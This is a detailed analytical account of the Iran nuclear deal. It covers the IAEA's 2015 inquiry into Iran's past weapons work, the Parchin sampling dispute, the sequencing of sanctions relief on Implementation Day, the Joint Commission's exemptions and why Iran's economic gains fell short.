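| Organisation | A managed weapons programme | No such programme, though Iran confirmed many details about the bodies involved | A structure suited to coordinating weapons-related work existed before the end of 2003 |
| Detonators | Several fired within a microsecond of each other, 2002–03 | Safer handling of conventional explosives, later oil drilling | Relevant to a nuclear device, with growing civilian and conventional uses |
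| Setting off explosives at many points | A large test with a hemisphere in 2003 | Conventional munitions only, never a hemisphere | Relevant to a nuclear device and a few other uses |
| Hydrodynamic tests | A firing chamber at the Parchin military complex | The building stored chemicals | The evidence does not support Iran's account |
| Computer modelling | Models of nuclear implosion devices | No such studies | Iran modelled a nuclear device before 2004 and between 2005 and 2009 |
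| Missile warhead | A new spherical payload for the Shahab-3 missile, 2002–03 | Videos of three workshops and visits to two | The two workshops match the documents |

Past weapons work mattered for future inspections. If inspectors know which workshops made the parts, who ran them and where the equipment went, they can check those people and places again. That work also affects how much warning the powers would have, because engineers who have already solved part of the design would need less time to build a bomb once they had the uranium.

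### The Roadmap, July to December 2015

The IAEA and Iran had made little progress before 2015. Ten rounds of talks between January 2012 and May 2013 produced no agreement. Under a new framework signed in November 2013, Iran accepted eighteen practical measures. It carried out the fifteen that concerned its declared nuclear programme before the end of 2014. By July 2015, it had finished one of the three that concerned weapons work.

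On 14 July 2015, the day the parties concluded the JCPOA, the IAEA's Yukiya Amano and Iran's Ali Akbar Salehi signed a "Roadmap" for settling the remaining questions about possible military dimensions by the end of the year.

| Deadline | Step | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Iran sends written explanations and related documents | Sent on the day |
| 15 September | The IAEA reviews them and sends questions | Sent on 8 September |
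| 15 October | Technical meetings, site visits and the Parchin arrangement are complete | Meetings on at least seven days and site work on five |
| Before the final report | Wrap-up meeting | 24 November, in Vienna |
| 15 December | Amano gives the IAEA's Board of Governors a final assessment "for action" | Report on 2 December, Board decision on 15 December |

Iran met its deadlines, but many of its answers were thin. For example, it said it had developed the fast detonators to prevent accidents with explosives. When inspectors asked for evidence in 2014, it listed five accidents, but the IAEA found that they did not fit the dates of the detonator work and had nothing to do with it. In October 2015 Iran listed six more, which did fit the dates, though at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also confirmed that a foreign expert, who had spent much of his career in his own country's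 nuclear weapons programme, had been in Iran from 1996 to 2001. It said he was there to make nanodiamonds, a process that can use explosives.

Iran would not discuss certain metalworking that it said was unrelated to nuclear devices. It also refused to discuss its modelling of high explosives because of the conventional military uses.

### Parchin and the dispute over samples

The hardest site was Parchin, where the IAEA had never been able to inspect the location it wanted to see. Member states had told the agency that in 2000 Iran installed a large cylinder there and put up a building around it. The cylinder matched a design for a chamber that could contain the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosives. The IAEA asked for access in February 2012. Satellite images then appeared to show Iran covering the building and replacing its walls and part of its roof. Iran also demolished five other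 structures and scraped the ground over a wide area.

The Roadmap left Parchin to a separate, confidential arrangement. In August 2015 a reporter was allowed to copy out a draft, which the Associated Press published as *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin* (2015). Under the draft, Iran would supply photographs and videos, seven samples from inside one building and two from points outside the complex. It would use its own equipment, with IAEA containers and seals. Amano would then visit "as a courtesy". Two officials told the Associated Press that the final text did not differ from the draft.

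According to VOA, the Associated Press reported that letting Iran use its own experts and equipment departed from normal procedure. In *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano on AP Report on Parchin* (2015), Amano said he was "disturbed" by suggestions that he had handed inspections over to Iran. He called the arrangement technically sound but said he was legally bound to keep it confidential, so outsiders could not check his assurance against its text.

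Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, argued on the Arms Control Association's website that Iranian technicians could take the samples without compromising the result. Inspectors normally wipe surfaces with small cloth squares themselves. But laboratories can detect billionths of a gram of nuclear material on these swipes, so Iran could reasonably worry that an inspector's clothes might carry traces from another country. Rauf assumed that the technicians would use IAEA kits while inspectors stood and watched.

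That assumption may not have held. On 21 September, the day after Amano's visit, Behrouz Kamalvandi of Iran's atomic energy organisation said that Iranian experts had taken the samples without inspectors present, according to Ynet's *Iran gives samples from military site to nuclear inspectors* (2015). The same day, Amano confirmed in *IAEA Director General Amano's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran* (2015) that Iranians had done the swiping, under the agency's "responsibility and monitoring". Both accounts could be true if inspectors monitored the work by camera, which Ynet says the draft allowed.

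The samples still counted against Iran's claim that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, because the IAEA found none of the residues that long storage would have left. It did find two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to support a conclusion. The samples also could not settle the agency's own suspicion, because Iran had refurbished the building and a test with a dummy core of some other dense metal would have left no uranium.

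Amano and his head of safeguards saw no chamber inside, only recent renovation, an oddly shaped floor and an unfinished ventilation system. In October Iran disputed the satellite evidence with an aerial photograph. The IAEA then obtained more images, which supported the presence of a large cylindrical object there in the summer of 2000. The agency established that the cylinder was no longer in the building but did not find out where it had gone. It concluded that Iran's work at the site since 2012 had "seriously undermined" verification.

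### What the final assessment found

In its final assessment, GOV/2015/68, the IAEA concluded that Iran carried out a range of activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device "as a coordinated effort" before the end of 2003. It found that some activities continued after 2003, but not as part of a coordinated effort. The clearest example is the computer modelling between 2005 and 2009, which the agency called incomplete and fragmented. The agency had "no credible indications" of weapons-related work after 2009.

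The IAEA also judged that none of this had gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some technical skills. It found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material to the suspected weapons work. Member states had reported that the AMAD Plan had kilograms of uranium metal available. The agency said any such quantity would have fallen within the normal margin of error in its accounting, so its records could not confirm or rule out the claim.

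The inquiry added little to the 2011 account. The agency had received no new information in four years on procurement, preparations for a nuclear test or the warhead's firing system. The US ambassador to the IAEA, Henry Ensher, told the Board that the report "should come as no surprise", according to The Iran Primer's *UN Closes File on Iran's Past Nuclear Work* (2015). President Rouhani, by contrast, said the IAEA had accepted that Iran never left its peaceful path. The speaker of parliament, Ali Larijani, came closer to the report's text, saying the agency had found "some research" and that every member state had a right to do such research.

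### Where the file stood in the order of steps

Annex V placed the inquiry under Adoption Day. In the EEAS copy, it requires Iran to carry out paragraph 66 of Annex I there, but does not list that paragraph among items 15.1 to 15.11, the steps on which sanctions relief depended. Paragraph 66 covered only four paragraphs of the Roadmap, which required Iran to send written explanations, attend the meetings, carry out the Parchin arrangement and finish by 15 October. Iran could have met these requirements while denying everything. The IAEA (2015) confirmed that these activities were complete by 15 October, three days before Adoption Day.

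The main text of the JCPOA, which the UN Security Council annexed to Resolution 2231, supports this reading. In paragraph 14, the six powers promised to submit a resolution to the IAEA's Board "with a view to closing the issue". They made this promise in July, almost five months before Amano reported. The paragraph preserved the Board's right to decide, so the other 29 members could have rejected the resolution. On paper, Iran could then have received relief with the file still open.

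Khamenei's October letter to Rouhani removed that possibility. He put off the uranium shipment and the work at Arak, both conditions of relief, until "after the PMD file is closed" (Reuters, 2015). Closing the file, which had not been a condition for Iran to meet, became one that Iran set for the powers. FDD (2015) objected that he was rewriting the timetable, under which Iran should have started both tasks after Adoption Day. However, Annex V set no dates for the individual steps, so Iran could wait without breaching the text. Waiting also put pressure on the Board, because refusing to close the file would have left more than eight tonnes of enriched uranium in Iran.

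The Board adopted its resolution, GOV/2015/72, by consensus on 15 December. Rauf writes in *Resolving concerns about Iran's nuclear programme* that the Board welcomed the IAEA's conclusions, but the resolution's text in The Iran Primer only "notes" the report. The Board also noted that Iran and the IAEA had carried out the Roadmap on schedule and that this "closes the Board's consideration of this item". The Board did not declare the questions resolved or Iran's answers truthful.

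Under the resolution, twelve earlier Board resolutions on Iran, from 2003 to 2012, would end only when Amano reported that Iran had finished items 15.1 to 15.11. After that, the Board would follow Iran under a new agenda item for up to ten years from Adoption Day, with quarterly reports. Amano could also report at any time if he had reasonable grounds for concern. The uranium left Iran thirteen days after the vote.

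### Should a full account have come first?

Critics of the deal wanted Iran to give a complete account before it received any relief. They argued that inspectors need a baseline, because they cannot notice when someone starts reusing equipment they did not know existed. The missing Parchin cylinder was an example. The powers also had the most leverage before they lifted sanctions, so a question they left open in December 2015 would be harder to press later. And if Iran could close an inquiry by answering on time, it might expect to do the same again.

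US officials replied that they already knew the main facts. Kerry said the assessment matched what the United States had long believed, and that the Additional Protocol would put the IAEA in a far better position to pursue future concerns. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Closes Iran’s Nuclear Past, Not its Future* (2015) added that Iran was never likely to confess after decades of denial, and that the JCPOA banned certain weapons-related activities even for conventional purposes. The ban partly fixed a weakness of the old inquiry, in which Iran could explain its detonators as ordinary military equipment. But the Arms Control Association agreed with the critics that Iran's partial cooperation must not become a precedent.

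The defenders' argument relied on access that was less certain than they implied. Rauf records that in October 2015 Iran's Guardian Council, which reviews legislation, approved a law under which inspectors could visit military sites only with permission from the Supreme National Security Council. He also says the allegations rested mainly on intelligence, and refers readers to an article by Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector who considered most of them groundless.

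Later events weakened Kelley's view more than the other two. On 30 April 2018 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented files that Israeli agents had taken from a warehouse in Tehran that January. The files described the AMAD Plan in detail, and Iran called them fabricated. The next day the IAEA (2018) restated its 2015 findings, which the files broadly matched for the years before 2004. But the 2015 assessment had already mentioned information that the engineers "fully recorded" their work before they stopped. The Roadmap called only for "related documents", and Iran did not hand over the engineers' records.

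In 2019 inspectors took samples at Turquzabad, a warehouse site in Tehran that Netanyahu had publicly named, and found particles of processed uranium. The following year Iran kept inspectors out of two more sites for months. When it let them in, they found processed uranium at both. One was Marivan, where the 2015 assessment had placed the large explosives test of 2003. The IAEA dropped its questions about the Marivan particles in 2023, after Iran offered a possible explanation, but did not find Iran's answers about the other sites credible.

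In a report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian. It judged that these sites had been part of a structured, undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared nuclear material. It had no credible indications that such a programme was still running. On 12 June the Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the first such finding since 2005. Israel attacked Iran the next day.

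Critics were right that the 2015 account was incomplete, and the gap concerned nuclear material, where the IAEA had been most reassuring. The 2015 assessment's dating of the programme held up better, since the 2025 report also placed the structured programme before the mid-2000s. Defenders were right that closing the file would not stop the agency from asking new questions, and the Additional Protocol gave inspectors the legal basis to enter the new sites. But the lead to Turquzabad came from Israel, not from Iran's declarations, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021.

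It is less clear that the powers could have obtained a full account by holding back relief. Iran gave the IAEA nothing of substance in talks in 2012 and 2013, when sanctions were tightening, and from 2019 to 2025 it accepted censure by the Board rather than explain the uranium particles. Demanding a confession would probably have left the powers with no deal and Iran with its 19,000 centrifuges. An AI agreement that required states to declare past activity before they received any benefit would face the same risk. The powers never tried the less drastic option of keeping the main relief tied to centrifuges and uranium while holding back some of the relief due in 2023 until Iran had satisfied the IAEA about undeclared material.

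## How verification released sanctions relief on 16 January 2016

By mid-January 2016 Iran had finished the listed nuclear steps. Under paragraph 14 of Annex V, in the EEAS copy, Implementation Day would occur when the IAEA had verified those steps and the EU and the United States had "simultaneously" lifted the sanctions assigned to them. Iran's commitments to apply the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to report a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build one, would also start only on that day. If the powers had received the IAEA's report and kept their sanctions, Iran could have argued that the day had not arrived and refused the wider inspections.

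### Forty confirmations in five pages

The IAEA gave its decision in GOV/INF/2016/1, dated 16 January. The agency confirmed forty points under the eleven headings of Annex V, 15.1 to 15.11. Seven cover centrifuges, uranium, heavy water and the Arak reactor, and the other four cover information and access. Under those four, Iran had handed over its long-term enrichment plan and an inventory of its centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, the thin flexible joints between tubes. It had also declared where it made these parts and let the IAEA continuously monitor the equipment used to make them.

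Iran had also let the IAEA use online enrichment monitors. As Davenport explains in *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*, these measure the uranium-235 in a cascade's pipes with a gamma-ray detector and send encrypted readings to the agency. Inspectors had previously relied on samples, and the laboratory results could take three weeks. The monitors mattered because the IAEA had certified Iran's position only "as of 16 January 2016", so later inspections would have to detect any breach after that date.

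Most of the forty points in the IAEA's report repeat the wording of Annex I in the past tense. The agency gave few measurements and no opinion on Iran's good faith. This made the report easy to act on, because a diplomat could check it against Annex V paragraph by paragraph, and it left governments little to argue about.

Outsiders could not check much of the IAEA's report. It listed "no more than 300 kg" of enriched uranium without giving the actual weight. Albright, Stricker and Kelleher-Vergantini, in *Implementation Day Report*, called the document "essentially an item-by-item checklist" that left several questions unanswered. They noted that the IAEA could not establish whether Iran had declared all its rotor tubes and bellows. They also kept their own estimate of breakout time at 7 to 13 months. The lower figure assumed that Iran would reinstall its stored IR-2m centrifuges.

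The IAEA confirmed the enrichment limit only for Iran's declared facilities. It did not certify that Iran had no secret programme, and the Additional Protocol was just starting to apply. Rauf, in *Implementation of the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in Iran*, records that throughout 2016 the agency described its search for undeclared material as ongoing. The IAEA also published less after Implementation Day. Its first report after that date had seven pages, while earlier ones routinely had more than 20, according to Iran Watch's *Iran’s Nuclear Veil*. The agency also stopped giving some of the details that outside experts needed to judge Iran's compliance.

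### How the powers prepared the relief

The powers had written much of the relief into law before Iran finished its work.

| Legal act | Date adopted | What put it into effect |
|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council Resolution 2231 | 20 July 2015 | The Council receives the IAEA's report |
| EU Regulation 2015/1861 and Decision 2015/1863 | 18 October 2015 | The Council of the EU notes that the IAEA has reported |
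| US waivers of sanctions laws | 18 October 2015 | The Secretary of State confirms that the IAEA has verified Iran's steps |
| US Executive Order 13716, revoking earlier orders | 16 January 2016 | The president signs it |
| US removals from sanctions lists, and new licences | 16 January 2016 | OFAC issues them |

The IAEA's report triggered the first three, so governments did not have to judge Iran's conduct again. The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2016/37* (2016) only "noted" that Amano had confirmed steps 15.1 to 15.11, and ruled that the October decision would apply from 16 January. The law firm Baker McKenzie gives the same starting date for the regulation. In the United States, Secretary of State Kerry had to confirm the verification, according to the U.S. Treasury and State Departments' *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016). His confirmation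 brought the October waivers into force.

The United States left more to the last day than the EU did. The waivers covered sanctions that Congress had passed into law. President Obama still had to cancel sanctions imposed by earlier executive orders, and OFAC had to remove names from its lists and issue licences. Iran had a written promise of these steps, but no signed documents.

The powers did not know the exact date the new relief would begin until very late. The EU's relief under the 2013 interim deal was due to expire at midnight on 14 January, and the Council extended it that day by written procedure, according to Agence Europe's *EU extends relief of certain sanctions* (2016). Without the extension, the old sanctions would have returned for the two days before the new relief began.

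### The order of events on 16 January

The main documents carry a date but no hour, so their order has to come from what each one required.

1. Inspectors in Iran finished their checks, and Amano sent his report to the IAEA's Board of Governors and the Security Council, as he said in a statement published by the IAEA (2016).
2. The Security Council's receipt of the report ended the seven earlier UN resolutions and started the shorter list of restrictions.
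3. The Council of the EU noted the report and published its decision in the EU's Official Journal the same day, which brought the decision into force.
4. Kerry confirmed the verification, and the US waivers took effect.
5. Obama signed the order revoking earlier ones, and OFAC removed the agreed names from its lists.
6. OFAC posted its guidance, a set of answers to common questions, a licence for foreign subsidiaries of US companies and a licensing policy for aircraft, which the Eren Law Firm (2016) lists.

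The EU's Federica Mogherini and Iran's foreign minister, Zarif, announced the result in a joint statement (2016). In OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016), the Treasury described the EU and US action as simultaneous with the verification, which in practice meant the same day. Some paperwork took longer. For example, the rule in OFAC's *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2016) that removed the old provisions took effect on 21 January.

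Amano, the EU's ministers, Kerry and Obama could each have stopped some or all of the relief that Saturday, but only by refusing openly. The IAEA was a suitable judge because it had no sanctions of its own to bargain with, though it depended for money on some of the governments that did. Rauf records that the agency expected to spend €9.2 million a year on the JCPOA and the Additional Protocol in Iran, and to cover all of it in 2016 from contributions outside its regular budget.

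### What the powers released and what they kept

| | Released on 16 January | Kept in force |
|---|---|---|
| EU sanctions | Bans on buying Iranian oil, gas and petrochemicals, investing in those industries, insuring Iranian business and moving money to and from Iran; asset freezes on the Central Bank and other listed bodies | Arms embargo; sanctions over terrorism and human rights; asset freezes on names linked to nuclear and missile work |
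| US secondary sanctions | Penalties on foreign companies for business with Iran in banking, oil, shipping, ports, insurance, gold and cars, and for some trade in metals and industrial software | Penalties for dealing with anyone still on the US blacklist; sanctions over terrorism, missiles, human rights, Syria and Yemen |
| US primary sanctions | Licences for passenger aircraft, foreign subsidiaries of US companies, and imports of carpets and foodstuffs | Nearly everything else |

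The full list is in the JCPOA's *Annex II*. Iran gained the most access to its own money when the United States dropped its limits on moving oil revenue held abroad. Iran no longer had to wait for instalments, as it had under the interim deal.

Removing names from the sanctions lists was as important as lifting the trade bans. The United States took the Central Bank of Iran, the National Iranian Oil Company and the National Iranian Tanker Company off its blacklist, so foreign firms could deal with them without risking US penalties. Americans still had to freeze property of the Iranian government and Iranian banks under a separate order, Executive Order 13599. The EU kept its ban on financial messaging in the regulation until Transition Day, but the ban applied only to listed banks, so a bank could use SWIFT again once the EU removed its name.

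The EU's relief was also less final than the word "terminate" suggests. The EU sets sanctions policy in a Council decision and applies it to companies through a regulation. On Implementation Day it ended the agreed parts of the regulation but only suspended the matching parts of the decision until Transition Day. Two days later, the British authorities told firms in a *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2016) that the EU had "in some cases only suspended" its measures.

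The American domestic embargo changed "only at the margins", according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2016). Even the aircraft licences were conditional, and the United States could stop issuing them without abandoning the rest of the deal if Iran used the aircraft for anything other than civil aviation or passed them to anyone on the blacklist. The remaining sanctions also made foreign banks cautious, which later reduced what Iran gained from the relief.

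### Other events that weekend

The United States and Iran announced a prisoner exchange the same weekend. National Review's *Why Was Iran Given Secret Exemptions from Key Nuclear-Deal Requirements?* (2016), a hostile commentary, treated the timing as no coincidence. The United States also agreed to pay Iran $1.7 billion to settle a claim at the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal over money Iran had paid for American arms before its 1979 revolution. Neither was a step in Annex V, and the IAEA's report did not depend on either. The governments may still have timed them to coincide with sanctions relief, since they were negotiating over all three.

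On 17 January the US Treasury sanctioned eleven people and organisations involved in Iran's ballistic missile programme. Iran had tested missiles in October and November 2015, when Resolution 1929 still banned it from testing missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The resolution ended on Implementation Day, but the United States had kept its own missile sanctions out of the deal. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the country's missiles were not designed for nuclear weapons, and the defence minister said the programme would continue.

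### The exemptions dispute

Because Annex V released the relief all at once, any unfinished item, however small, could have delayed all of it. This gave Iran a strong reason to complete the list. It also gave both sides a reason to be flexible about the last few items, because neither wanted to lose the whole exchange over an item like contaminated waste. They settled these items in the Joint Commission, where the JCPOA required consensus for most decisions, so Iran could not relax a limit without American and European agreement.

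| Item and date of decision | What the JCPOA required | What the Joint Commission decided |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel, 24 December 2015 | Make near-20% oxide into fuel plates, send it abroad or dilute it | Unfinished plates go abroad and return in lots of up to 5 kg; finished fuel must be irradiated |
| Uranium waste, January 2016 | Hold no more than 300 kg of enriched UF6, or the equivalent in other forms | Low-level waste "deemed unrecoverable" does not count |
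| Hot cells, 14 January 2016 | Operate none above 6 cubic metres without the Commission's approval | Iran may keep 19 larger cells, with IAEA checks on their use |
| Heavy water, 14 January 2016 | Deliver any excess above 130 tonnes to an international buyer | The excess may wait abroad for a buyer, with IAEA verification |

One of these decisions (Joint Commission, 2015) also required Iran to irradiate all its finished reactor fuel until it gave off at least 1 rem an hour at one metre, and to keep it above that level for fifteen years. At that rate, a worker standing a metre away would reach the annual US limit of 5 rem in five hours. The radiation would make the fuel harder to steal or reprocess, but it would not stop a determined state.

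The Joint Commission (2016) approved hot cells well above the size limit, with volumes of about 9 to 47 cubic metres based on the dimensions it listed. It allowed Iran to use them only for isotopes and, in five of the cells, for examining irradiated material. In its heavy-water decision, the Joint Commission (2016) let Iran meet the heavy-water limit by moving the water abroad before it had a buyer. This weakens the Institute for Science and International Security's later argument that such water still counted toward the limit. The United States bought 32 tonnes for $8.6 million later that year.

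The Commission kept all of this confidential until 1 September, when *JCPOA Exemptions Revealed* (Albright and Stricker, 2016) reported that the Commission had secretly exempted some of Iran's uranium and facilities. Albright and Stricker's organisation, the Institute for Science and International Security, had taken no position on whether the parties should implement the deal. A senior official had told them that some facilities would otherwise have failed the test on Implementation Day. Another said the exempted waste would have put Iran over the 300 kg cap, but they did not know how much waste there was. They also reported an exemption for some near-20% uranium in "lab contaminant" and argued that Iran could recover such material in a crisis. *U.S., others agreed to 'secret' exemptions for Iran after nuclear deal* (Landay, 2016) attributes their information to several officials of governments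 involved in the negotiations.

State Department spokesman John Kirby replied the same day that the Commission had not loosened any commitment or let Iran keep extra material that it could use in a breakout (State Department, 2016). He pointed out that the JCPOA made the Commission's work confidential and allowed larger hot cells with its approval. He also said that Iran had never exceeded 300 kg of "usable" low-enriched uranium. Reporters objected that the word "usable" does not appear in the limit. Kirby would not say whether the Commission had granted exemptions.

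The parties published the decisions on 23 December 2016, when the IAEA circulated eight documents at Mogherini's request, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 21 December 2016 to the Agency* (2016). The documents confirm the main facts in the Institute's account. Press TV (2016) quotes the passage that excludes unrecoverable waste from the stockpile. The Washington Institute judged that four of the documents contained concessions beyond the JCPOA. That seems too strong for the hot cells, because Annex I let the Commission approve larger ones, but it is fairer for the waste, because the Commission had narrowed a limit that covered every chemical form. If the Institute's official was right, Iran's stockpile on 16 January was over 300 kg under the July 2015 wording but below it under the wording the parties had agreed since.

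None of this changed the deal much in physical terms. The Wisconsin Project's *The Real Problem with Iran’s Nuclear Exemptions Is Secrecy* called the exemptions minor and objected mainly that the public could not see them. The IAEA's short report added to the secrecy. If the agency had published the weight of the stockpile and what that figure left out, readers would have learned about the waste in January. This would have posed little risk to the relief, since every party had already agreed to the exemptions.

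The Institute for Science and International Security's *In Response to Reactions over Our JCPOA Exemptions Paper* argued that even a small exemption would make the next one harder to refuse. Albright and Stricker had already reported that another 100–200 kg of low-enriched uranium remained in the pipes and tanks of a mothballed plant for converting uranium gas into oxide powder. On Implementation Day the parties had counted this material towards the cap. On 10 January 2017 the Joint Commission (2017) decided to stop counting any that proved unrecoverable, and this time it set out a process for deciding what was unrecoverable.

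## Why Iran received less relief than it expected

By the end of 16 January 2016 the powers had made the legal changes they had promised for that day. Iran's gains from those changes depended on foreign banks and companies, which were not parties to the deal. Arms Control Today quotes President Rouhani's claim the next day that "the Iranian economy became a global one". Two years later, Iran's representative on the board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) wrote that the "dividend" from the deal had so far been "small and uncertain". His statement accompanies the IMF's regular review of Iran's economy, *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018).

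### How much of its own money Iran could reach

Iran's largest restricted funds were oil earnings held abroad. The estimates of what the deal would release differed by a factor of three.

| Source | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| FDD, August 2015 | About $100 billion | Restricted money Iran would gain access to |
| US official, May 2016 | $50 billion | Reserves Iran could use since Implementation Day |
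| Valiollah Seif, governor of Iran's central bank | About $32 billion | Assets the deal would release |
| IMF, February 2017 | About $30 billion | Blocked assets and oil receipts actually released |

FDD (2015) used its figure to argue that the deal gave Iran too much too early. The US official's figure comes from a Senate hearing exchange published by Senator Cotton's office (2016). The official agreed that sanctions had blocked $100 billion before the deal, but said Iran could now use half of that.

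Iran had already committed much of the rest. According to the Washington Institute, both Seif and US Treasury Secretary Jacob Lew said that Iran had committed $20 billion or more to future purchases. The Treasury also left out tens of billions that Iran had lent to its own energy companies and banks and was unlikely to recover. Fortune (2015) similarly explained that estimates differed because some assets would be easy to recover and others would probably stay tied up. It also reported sharp criticism inside Iran over the conflicting figures.

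Nobody has published a calculation that explains the difference between the Treasury's $50 billion and Seif's $32 billion. Both sides had reasons to choose their numbers carefully, since the Treasury was answering critics who said $100 billion, and Seif, as central bank governor, may have wanted to dampen hopes of a spending spree. The IMF's figure is close to Seif's, but it counts money released by early 2017, whereas the Treasury estimated how much Iran was free to use, and Iran may have left some of that money abroad. Even $30 billion was a large sum, since Iran would have needed three and a half years to receive it at the interim deal's monthly rate.

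### What recovered and what did not

The IMF's figures follow the Iranian year, which ends on 20 March, so 2015/16 was almost over when the main relief began. The 2017/18 figures are estimates from March 2018. The IMF drew on Iranian government data and, for oil, on the International Energy Agency.

| | 2015/16 | 2016/17 | 2017/18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude oil exports (million barrels a day) | 1.45 | 2.15 | 2.46 |
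| Oil and gas export earnings ($ billion) | 26.9 | 49.8 | 63.7 |
| Growth of the whole economy (%) | −1.6 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Growth outside oil (%) | −3.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Unemployment (%) | 11.0 | 12.4 | 11.8 |
| Net foreign direct and portfolio investment ($ billion) | 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Official reserves at year end ($ billion) | 128.4 | 120.7 | 111.7 |

Iran's crude exports recovered quickly, and by 2017/18 they were about as high as in early 2012, before the toughest sanctions. This required little from foreigners, because the wells and customers already existed and the EU and the United States only had to stop penalising the buyers. Growth slowed in 2017/18 partly because Iran had reached a production cap, unrelated to sanctions, that it had agreed with OPEC, the oil exporters' group.

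Iran's economy grew 12.5% in 2016/17, its first year of relief, far above the 4 to 5.5% the IMF had forecast in late 2015. But oil accounted for nearly 10 of those percentage points. The oil industry employs few people, and unemployment rose that year. According to the IMF's 2018 report, incomes were at the same level as a decade earlier, and there were street protests in several cities in late 2017.

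Trade with Europe also grew fast from a low base. Iran's exports to the EU rose 344% in 2016, although its imports from the EU rose only 26%.

Foreign investment is harder to judge. The Financial Tribune's *UNCTAD* gives the UN trade and development body's figures for direct investment entering Iran each calendar year. Investment fell from $4.66 billion in 2012 to $2.05 billion in 2015, then rose to $3.37 billion in 2016 and $5.01 billion in 2017. The Iran Times' *Foreign investment fell by third last year* (2019) calls the 2017 total by far the highest in any year, but it was only about 8% above the 2012 total and little more than 1% of Iran's output. The IMF's figures are lower, partly because they subtract money flowing out of Iran. Iran's government had hoped to attract $100 billion to oil and gas alone.

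Foreign investors planned to spend much more in Iran than they actually did. Approved foreign projects rose almost fivefold in 2016, according to Iran's representative at the IMF, who said such projects take years to turn into spending. That explanation is reasonable, but two years of relief were too short to test it. The IMF's staff still found that investment was arriving more slowly than anticipated and blamed "heightened uncertainty".

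### Oil money that stayed abroad

Iran also had trouble collecting what it earned. From March 2016 to March 2018 it earned about $35 billion more from foreign trade and services than it spent, yet its official reserves fell by about $17 billion. Over the same period it extended about $41 billion in net trade credit, meaning it had delivered goods, mostly oil, without yet being paid.

Some trade credit is normal, since buyers rarely pay on the day a tanker unloads, but the IMF attributed the build-up to Iran's difficulty transferring export earnings from some of its trading partners. If most of the $41 billion was money Iran wanted to move but could not, Iran was accumulating hard-to-reach funds faster than the deal had released them. How much of it was stuck is unknown. The accounts for 2016/17 also contain $7.3 billion of unexplained outflows, and the IMF named high imports and capital leaving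 the country as other reasons for the falling reserves.

Ordinary Iranians felt this through the exchange rate. Central banks sell foreign currency to support their own. Batmanghelidj, who runs the Bourse & Bazaar Foundation, a think tank on Iran's economy, explains that the reserves a country can reach also determine how much foreign currency its companies can get. In February 2018 the rial's market rate was almost 30% weaker than the official one. Iran had planned to merge the two rates by March 2018 but postponed the merger for a year, largely because the country's weak links with foreign banks made it hard for the central bank to intervene in the currency market.

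### Why the large banks stayed away

Banks usually make payments in another country through an account at a bank there, called a correspondent. According to the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2016 Article IV Consultation* (2017), Iranian banks had 293 foreign correspondents in 2010, 26 in 2015 and 238 in 2016. But the new correspondents were small and medium-sized banks. The big international banks, which finance aircraft, refineries and large trade deals, mostly refused to become correspondents.

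The United States kept its primary sanctions, which restricted dollar payments between foreign companies and Iran as well as trade between Americans and Iranians. If an Asian refiner owed Iran dollars for oil, its bank would normally ask a correspondent bank in New York to move the money to the seller's bank. The New York bank was a US person, so it could not handle the payment, even though the JCPOA let the refiner buy the oil. Until November 2008, the US Treasury had allowed such transfers if they began and ended at foreign banks outside Iran. The JCPOA did not restore that exemption.

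The refiner could pay in euros instead, and Iran increasingly priced its oil in euros. Iran also arranged with some countries to convert its dollar holdings into other currencies. But a big European bank has a New York branch and handles thousands of dollar payments a day. It would need to keep that branch, its American employees and any dollar conversion out of every Iranian deal. A small regional bank with little American business could do this more easily, which is consistent with mostly smaller banks returning to Iran.

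In June 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to breaking US sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. HSBC had paid $1.9 billion in 2012 to settle money-laundering and sanctions cases, and Commerzbank paid $1.45 billion in 2015. Even a small risk of such a fine could outweigh the profit from lending to Iran. Suppose a bank lends an Iranian company $100 million for five years at a profit of 2% a year, earning $10 million. If it sees more than about a 1-in-900 chance of a fine as large as BNP Paribas's, it should refuse the loan.

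The bank would be overestimating the danger, since BNP Paribas had hidden forbidden payments for years, which is very different from making an open, lawful loan. But a compliance officer who approves a loan gains nothing if it goes well and may lose their career if it goes badly. Some banks were also still under agreements with US prosecutors that a new offence could have reopened.

The Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, owns or influences companies in construction, energy, telecoms and shipping. The Guard stayed on the US blacklist, so a bank had to find out who owned or controlled each Iranian customer, and the IMF found company ownership in Iran opaque. A bank that missed a hidden shareholder could not rely on the JCPOA for protection.

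Foreign lenders had reasons unrelated to US law to be wary of Iran's banks. The banks' capital, which absorbs losses, had fallen to 4.9% of their risk-weighted assets by June 2017, against an international minimum of 8%. About 11% of their loans had gone bad. Iran's authorities told the IMF that bad loans and other frozen assets made up 28% of the banks' total assets.

Iran was also in poor standing with the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In June 2016 the FATF began a twelve-month suspension of its call for special measures against Iran while it monitored whether Iran carried out an agreed reform plan. In March 2018 the main legal changes were still before Iran's parliament. The IMF warned that Iran could lose the accounts it had regained with European banks if it did not carry out the reforms.

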